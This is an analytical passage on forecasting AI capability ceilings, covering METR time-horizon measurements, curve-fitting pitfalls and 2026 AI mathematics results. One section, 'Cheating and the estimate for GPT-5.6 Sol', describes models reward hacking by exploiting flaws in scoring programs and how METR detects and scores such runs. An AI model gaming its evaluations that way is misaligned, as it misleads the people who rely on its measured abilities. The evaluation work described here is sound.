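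Narayanan gave the fullest recent version of the argument in a keynote at ICML in July 2026, which he published in AI as Normal Technology under the title *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He describes four stages between an invention and its effect on the economy. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and whole organisations restructure around the technology.

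He expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators gained little. The real gains came about 40 years later, when owners had learned to rearrange the factory floor around the assembly line and had changed how they hired and trained workers.

Software engineering has the same problem on a smaller scale. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. AI greatly shortens the coding, but coding was only about a third of the work. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster.

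He also separates reliability from accuracy. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

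These arguments explain why a rapid rise in ability might have slow effects, and they would hold whether ability followed an exponential or a logistic curve. Slow adoption is therefore not evidence that AI is near its ceiling, nor is a steep capabilities index evidence that the economy is about to change.

Narayanan also says AI is much better at verifiable tasks than at others, and that creative work is the hardest to verify. He thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos rules out precise predictions a year ahead and people are already close to the limit. The weather example is sound, but it doesn't show how many other tasks are like it.

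He and Kapoor worked with a large group of collaborators to test AI agents on open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

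Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the study, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Still, the agents had time and money left when they stopped, so in these two cases judgement limited them more than compute did.

Progress could be very uneven even within one field. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research expects a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90% reliability.

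### Famous open problems in mathematics

The uneven view predicts that AI will progress fastest in mathematics, and in 2026 its progress there was faster than almost anyone expected. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that in January the mathematician Daniel Litt put the best models at about the level of a contest problem. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

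The International Mathematical Olympiad stopped being a useful measure of AI progress once AI reached the maximum score. *When machines do math* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the best AI scores were 28 out of 42 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The scores could not rise any further after July 2026, just as AI began to solve research problems in large numbers.

In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open math problems. At the company's public prices for its Sol model, the successful runs would have cost about $2,000 in total. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the company had tried other major problems without success, and that the ten included no Millennium Prize problem "(yet)". Each of the seven Millennium problems carries a $1 million prize,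 and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

In September OpenAI solved a second, the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow, in 88 hours. The effort was far larger, using 10,000 agents and costing millions of dollars, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It was not wholly independent of human work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had used the same route that he and a colleague were already following with AI tools. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

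On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 maths problems. It had posed about 4,000, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026), so the success rate was about 9%. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that most solutions came from a single prompt. One result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

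On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude's work then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026), Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called the October result a "colossal shock" and said this one was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

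Well-informed people had expected a much longer wait. Anthropic said in August that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. In October Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist, thought a solution unlikely before 2050, according to The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. These results rule out the idea that AI's mathematical ability had levelled off by early 2026, because a model that had reached its ceiling at contest level in January could not have produced them.

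Solutions to famous problems don't give a growth rate, because the problems have no common scale of difficulty. Part of the autumn rush also came from people first asking for proofs that existing models could already produce, which makes the growth in ability look steeper than it was. After OpenAI announced its ten solutions, users got two models that were already on the market to prove one of the same results. OpenAI has not released data on the roughly 3,600 problems that its agents failed to solve, which would be the best evidence of where the present limit lies.

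The main objection is that answers in mathematics can be checked, so fast progress there is weak evidence about other kinds of work. The results refute a general ceiling on AI ability at the level of early 2026, but they fit well with the view that AI improves faster in some fields than in others.

They are harder to reconcile with what Narayanan said about creativity. In July he thought language models were nowhere close to the moments of insight that connect distant fields, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow domains. The Riemann hypothesis is not a narrow domain, but nobody knows yet whether its proof contains such an insight, because no person fully understands the proof. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier to understand. Tao said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from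 the work.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel sees mathematics as a preview of what AI will do in other fields. He put this view to Grant Sanderson, of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, in July 2026. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking him three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now concedes that he was right. Even after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI still cannot do everything a human can, since the models that Epoch AI tested that same month fell short of its standard for employees.

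## Whether past data can reveal a ceiling in advance

Sceptics and optimists mostly argue over the same graph, METR's record of time horizons. Fitting a curve to the data so far doesn't settle where it will level off, because the measurements are far from exact and nobody knows whether the curve is logistic. If it were, three exact measurements would be enough to fix all three of its constants, including its ceiling.

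### A ceiling of 1,000 hours

Suppose time horizons follow a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months and a ceiling of 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. When the horizon is h hours, the local doubling time a forecaster would calculate from the curve's slope is 4 / (1 − h/1,000) months. The table starts at 16 hours, roughly the level METR reported for Claude Mythos. The last column shows the horizon on the same date if growth had stayed exponential from the start.

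| Time horizon | Months since 16 hours | Local doubling time | Exponential on the same date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0 | 4.1 months | 16.3 hours |
| 100 hours | 11 | 4.4 months | 111 hours |
| 250 hours | 17 | 5.3 months | 333 hours |
| 500 hours | 24 | 8.0 months | 1,000 hours |

With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the horizon would grow from 16 to 100 hours in eleven months, while the local doubling time would rise by only about ten days. If the ceiling were 10,000 hours instead, the horizon would reach 110 hours in the same period. To tell the two ceilings apart at that stage, METR would have to measure a difference of 10%.

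Its measurements are much less precise than that. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the confidence intervals for recent models often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so a true horizon of 100 hours could easily be measured as 60 or 170.

The growth rate is just as hard to estimate. Suppose METR measures two models released a year apart, the true horizon doubled three times in between, and each measurement has a 95% interval extending a factor of two either way. The estimated doubling time could then be between 2.7 and 7.6 months. With eight models spread evenly over the year, the range narrows to between about three and six months, which is still too wide to distinguish a doubling time of 4.0 months from one of 4.4. By the time the logistic curve is at half the exponential's value, it has reached 500 hours and has only one doubling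 left before its ceiling.

Measuring more models helps only if the errors in their estimates are independent, and some errors affect all the newest models together. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but this falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks whose text is public. Other reasonable ways of relating success to task length lower recent estimates by up to 35%. The task lengths are also uncertain, and correcting for this might lower estimates by another 30%, although METR cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%.

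Most of these choices affect the newest models' results much more than older models' results, because the newest models are near the upper end of METR's range of tasks and older models are in the middle. A different analysis can therefore create or remove a bend at the end of the graph, where a slowdown would first appear. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not have followed the curve in this example to 100 hours.

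Even a real slowdown in the growth of time horizons might not mean that AI is improving more slowly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to see how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same relationship. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 hours, time horizons will grow more slowly even if AI improves as fast as before.

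### The record of S-curve forecasts

Other fields have met this problem many times. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain it with a general equation for S-shaped growth:

y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here y is the level, y′ is its rate of change, k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K, the unused share of the ceiling K. Damping has hardly begun in the early data, so they give a good estimate of k but almost no information about H.

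If the damping doesn't follow the logistic formula, early data may contain no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a process whose damping factor stays at exactly 1 until the level reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line. Until then, growth is exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. Something similar can happen when a new product sells first to enthusiasts and only later to everyone else. If the two groups behave differently, early sales don't reveal when the second group will stop buying.

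An S-curve fitted to early data tends to put the ceiling too low. In his passage on logistic forecasts in the handbook *Forecasting* (2020), Theodore Modis warns that the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Marketing studies of how new products spread show the same bias. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 1997) reports that the estimated final number of buyers was often close to the number who had already bought by the last date in the data.

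Sandberg and colleagues add that early fits tend to put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling near twice the present level. For a logistic curve these are the same error, since the level at the inflection point is half the ceiling. They ran a simulation in which the true ceiling was 1. Their procedure initially treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so its average estimate started at the correct value of 1. Five noisy measurements from before the inflection point lowered the average estimate to 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate in advance, the average was 1.04.

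Several public attempts to predict a ceiling from past data failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick) projected that total American cases would level off at 1.76 million. The United States eventually recorded more than 100 million.

A close fit to past data does not make a forecast reliable. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* (2020) fitted logistic curves to French case numbers from the first weeks of March 2020, using different start and end dates. Every curve had an R² above 0.99, meaning it accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the data, but the forecasts depended heavily on the last few days of data. METR's exponential trend also fits past data closely, with an R² of 0.98, but that does not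 show whether the trend will continue.

Fits become reliable later in the curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point. When the data cover most of the curve, a fit can estimate the ceiling precisely. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to all the oil the United States has produced by traditional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the 95% uncertainty on the ceiling is 2.8% either way.

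The first signs of a slowdown are not enough to predict a ceiling, however. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first COVID-19 wave in Spain and found that slower growth in new infections did not show when they would peak, or whether they would peak at all under the measures in force.

### The logistic fit to METR's data

Kwa and colleagues considered a logistic curve in an appendix to METR's original study and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. In their two-component model, which separates the base model from reasoning, base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

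They then compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between a curve and the measured time horizons. A lower error means a closer fit.

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27 | Squared error in the time horizons themselves |
| Two components, both logistic | 204 | Probability of the observed successes and failures on tasks |
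| METR's exponential | 340 | Squared error in the logarithms of the horizons |
| Two components, both flexible splines | 512 | Probability of the observed successes and failures on tasks |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | Probability of the observed successes and failures on tasks |

The logistic curve seems to fit much better, with an error less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential. If the errors are in squared minutes, as their size implies, the logistic curve typically misses by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential.

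But the comparison favours the logistic curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted only that curve by minimising the error they used for scoring. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues scored the curves in raw minutes, where a 10% miss on GPT-5, with a horizon of 137 minutes, counts almost 1,200 times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the last few models, and the six years of earlier growth hardly affect them.

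The bottom row of the table shows how much the fitting procedure matters. The two-component exponential model reduces to a simple exponential like METR's if its reasoning component is removed, so it should be able to fit the data at least as well. But its error is more than eight times as large, because the procedure was optimising something other than that error.

The comparison is also in-sample: Ge and colleagues judged each curve on the data they had used to fit it. Such a test favours curves with more adjustable constants, and the logistic has three while the exponential has two. They acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair.

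New models soon made it possible to test the fit on new data. The supposed inflection point, where the fitted logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, came two months before GPT-5's release. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, its ceiling is therefore at most about five hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, had already reached that level. METR added it to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but the preprint's data stop one record earlier. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. Even the lower end of its wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the implied ceiling. Claude Mythos followed in May at about sixteen hours.

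METR had changed its tasks and testing software in January, so the later results aren't perfectly comparable, but the change is too small to make the curve fit them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR remeasured 14 older models, the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

These results refute the simple logistic curve. They don't show whether the two-component model is right, because METR's graph ends with Mythos in May, before that model's forecast diverges from METR's exponential.

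Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They allowed that such growth might continue, and did not claim that there was a five-hour ceiling. Their paper is not entirely consistent about this, since they say in the abstract that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and in the conclusion they describe growth as levelling off or possibly linear. The failure of their curve refutes that stronger reading. The criticism of METR's appendix still stands, because one procedure put the inflection point in the distant future and another, using very similar data, put it in the recent past, so neither date deserved much confidence.

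METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. It sees no sign that growth is slowing, and it says that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. The second reason is right, but it also applies to optimistic forecasts, because if the data can't show where the ceiling is, they can't show that it is far away.

### Acceleration and competing trajectories

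A fairer way to compare curves is to fit each one to the data up to a certain date and check its predictions against later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curve shapes, judging them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months. It repeated the test as each new model arrived and checked whether leaving out a few data points changed the ranking.

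The analysis covered four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. On the first three, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Overall, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

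WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up similarly.

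This result supports part of Ge and colleagues' account, since they also date a new phase of growth to the arrival of reasoning. It is weaker evidence on whether that phase is ending. None of Epoch AI's eight shapes has a ceiling. The slowest is a straight line, which means steady exponential growth when the measure is the logarithm of the time horizon. Two shapes combine separate straight lines and could have shown a slowdown if the later line had been flatter, but Epoch AI did not test any curve that gradually levels off.

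*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compared four trends in AI ability, including such a curve. It used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. The model estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI system at the same time, and assumes that ability follows a chosen trend. All four trends fitted METR's data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well, but their forecasts were very different, as the average dates for reaching a 50% success rate show.

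| Trend in ability | Tasks that take a person a month | Tasks that take a person 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, so that the time horizon grows exponentially | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating, with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from discussions of the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. AI reaches it in 2032 on a linear trend, in 2029 on a quadratic one, and practically never on a saturating one, although the three curves are similar over past data. The saturating curve almost always levels off before it reaches one month, which is consistent with how S-curves fitted to early data generally tend to have low ceilings.

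A commenter from METR replied that Moss had left out the data from 2019 onwards, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models. The four trends still fitted about equally well, although they all fitted poorly at a kink around the time of the first reasoning models.

Moss and Epoch AI therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the data since then are too few to show whether it is now steady, still accelerating or beginning to slow. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as its pair of lines, so it could not give a precise growth rate.

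All these comparisons depend on a statistical model of the tasks, and the choice of model can change the results a great deal. Moss calculated that METR's figures at 80% success were about ten times too high, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's. He suspected that much of the gap came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated, which include most of the longest ones. By Moss's calculation, correcting even a tenfold error of this kind would move the forecast dates by only about a year or two, because it would lower the whole curve without changing its slope.

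### Curve fits and mechanisms

A curve fit estimates the present growth rate well. It can also confirm a slowdown already well under way, and rule out a specific ceiling once new models pass it, as Opus 4.6 passed the five-hour ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound in most cases, and Modis advises trying several fits and favouring the highest ceiling. Both rules correct for a known bias but don't give an upper limit.

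An upper limit has to come from knowledge of what causes the growth to stop. In the simplest model of an epidemic, new infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R0 is between 2 and 3, the threshold is between 50% and 67%. This estimate is rough, but it is available before the growth in cases slows, and early case counts could not provide it without the model. In the Zika study, knowledge about mosquitoes similarly narrowed the estimates of the outbreak's final size, because mosquito numbers in Brazil fall sharply from May and the outbreak had to start declining before then.

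For AI, the nearest equivalent is knowledge of the inputs. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower exponential growth in 2026 or 2027, rather than a ceiling. The reason resembles Ord's: once reinforcement learning uses a large share of developers' compute, the amount it uses can grow only about as fast as the total. The forecast gives a cause, a date and a direction, so it would be informative if it proved wrong.

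Forecasts based on a mechanism can also be wrong. Hubbert correctly predicted the 1970 peak in American oil production, but he expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising. He was right that the amount of oil is finite, but he underestimated how much people would be able to extract.

AI forecasters are in a weaker position than Hubbert was, because they have no accepted theory of the quantity they are trying to predict. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the situation with the study of heat before thermodynamics explained what temperature is. Researchers can estimate how much compute developers will have in 2028, but they have no comparable way to calculate the length of the tasks AI systems will be able to complete with it.

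## How fast task length is growing

METR's time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023. If AI were close to a ceiling, the doubling time would be getting longer, but so far it has shortened. The strength of this evidence depends on how METR measures task length and on how well its method works for models that can do most of its longest tasks.

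### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours average to four hours. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

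The original 170 tasks take a person from about a second to around 30 hours. One of the shortest is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips. METR counts only coherent pieces of work as tasks, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

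METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, runs it six times on each of the same tasks and scores the results automatically. The time horizon does not measure how long the AI works, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the task's length t in minutes:

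ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β) minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion. These values imply a β of about 0.56 and an α of about 4.0, which give GPT-5 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

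Finally, METR plots the models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model to describe how its success rate falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero as tasks get longer. The logistic curves in the debate about ceilings describe how ability changes over time, so the shape of METR's curve has no bearing on whether AI progress will level off. Horizons could grow exponentially forever even if every model's success rate followed a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential either.

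### Doubling times of three to seven months

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The table compares 50% horizons on the old and new suites. METR published the first five rows in January, before its March correction lowered recent estimates.

| Model | Release | Original suite | January 2026 suite | 95% interval, January 2026 suite |
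|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
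| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | – | 16 hours or more | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The new suite lowered the estimate for the oldest model and raised the estimates for the newest ones, so the trend became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The next table shows the effect on the doubling time, which also depends heavily on the start date.

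| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and is the least certain. The evidence that growth has sped up since 2023 is firmer, because the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 on the January suite (107 to 161 days) is just below the original suite's interval for the whole period (162 to 223 days).

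### Models that outgrew the tasks

To find the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it had too few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR must build much longer ones. The January suite had helped a little, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

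The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which quotes Rein, concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, the limit of what the suite can measure reliably.

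On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a suite with longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task AI can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse than people.

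A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. It lies between the January suite's figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so it shows neither a clear acceleration nor a slowdown. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate. According to Naam, Todd used Anthropic's internal capabilities index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is only a partial check, because it relies on METR's earlier results to convert an index score into hours.

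If a work week is 40 hours, AI is well ahead of earlier forecasts. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes about two doublings. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach 167 hours in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in late 2027 if it doubles every seven.

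The result is also evidence against Ge and colleagues' two-component model, whose forecast falls below METR's seven-month trend after July 2026. Even the trend implied a horizon of less than 20 hours by December. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were only half METR's estimate, it would still have been above the trend in September.

An error of that size is possible, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and it would greatly change the most recent growth rate. A rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon were really 20 hours and the February figure were right, the doubling time would be more than nine months. The error matters much less over longer periods. The average doubling time since March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, is about 4.5 months if GPT-6 Astra's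 horizon is 40 hours and 5.0 months if it is 20. METR's data are therefore much better evidence about the past three years than about whether growth slowed in the past six months.

### Cheating and the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide on the final scores. METR gave no firm figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

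A made-up example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, but a third of those passes are cheats. Suppose also that cheating is about as common on tasks of other lengths, and that success falls with length as quickly as METR typically finds. If METR counts the cheats as successes, the success rate on 16-hour tasks is 60% and the model's 50% horizon is about 26 hours. If it counts them as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is about 10 hours. If it leaves those runs out, the model succeeds in 50% of the remaining runs and the horizon is about 16 hours.

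Counting a cheat as a success overstates the model's ability, because cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate it, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, but it might well cheat mostly when it is stuck.

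### From 50% to 80% and beyond

Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. How much a higher bar shortens the horizon depends on why models fail.

In the simplest case, a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of every task. If that risk is λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

P(t) = exp(−λt)

The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / λ, and the 80% horizon is ln 1.25 / λ. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.32, so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model.

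The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is larger. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. In tdo's figures, the ratio is 0.22 for o3 and 0.18 for GPT-5. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

This suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If half the tasks carried 10 times as much risk per minute as the other half, the ratio would fall from 0.32 to about 0.25. With 30 times as much risk, it would fall to 0.19, close to the measured values.

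GPT-5's results support this explanation. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of each would all end the same way on only about 3% of the tasks. GPT-5 therefore failed mostly because particular tasks were beyond it, and much less because of random slips on tasks it could do.

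The next table shows what this means for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column extends the type of curve METR uses, with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant risk of failure | Horizon with the measured ratio of one fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
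| 95% | 3 hours | 1 h 20 min |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

The figures in the bottom rows are extrapolated. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred were impossible because of errors, even a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon. Even the 80% figures are uncertain, since reanalyses have produced much higher and much lower values.

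The length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability is much shorter than the length at 50%, but it can still grow quickly. GPT-5 raised the record at 50% reliability from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, and the record at 80% from 20 to 25 minutes. Both rose by about a quarter.

In the same discussion, a commenter called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. One of the scenario's curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold in the remaining months. No model did so by December, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours the following spring. Part of this increase came from the change of suite. Still, the forecast that had looked far too high in August was only a few months early.

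### Errors in the human times

The statistical criticisms of METR's graph mostly concern how METR measures task length. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He says the tasks are contrived and that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers.

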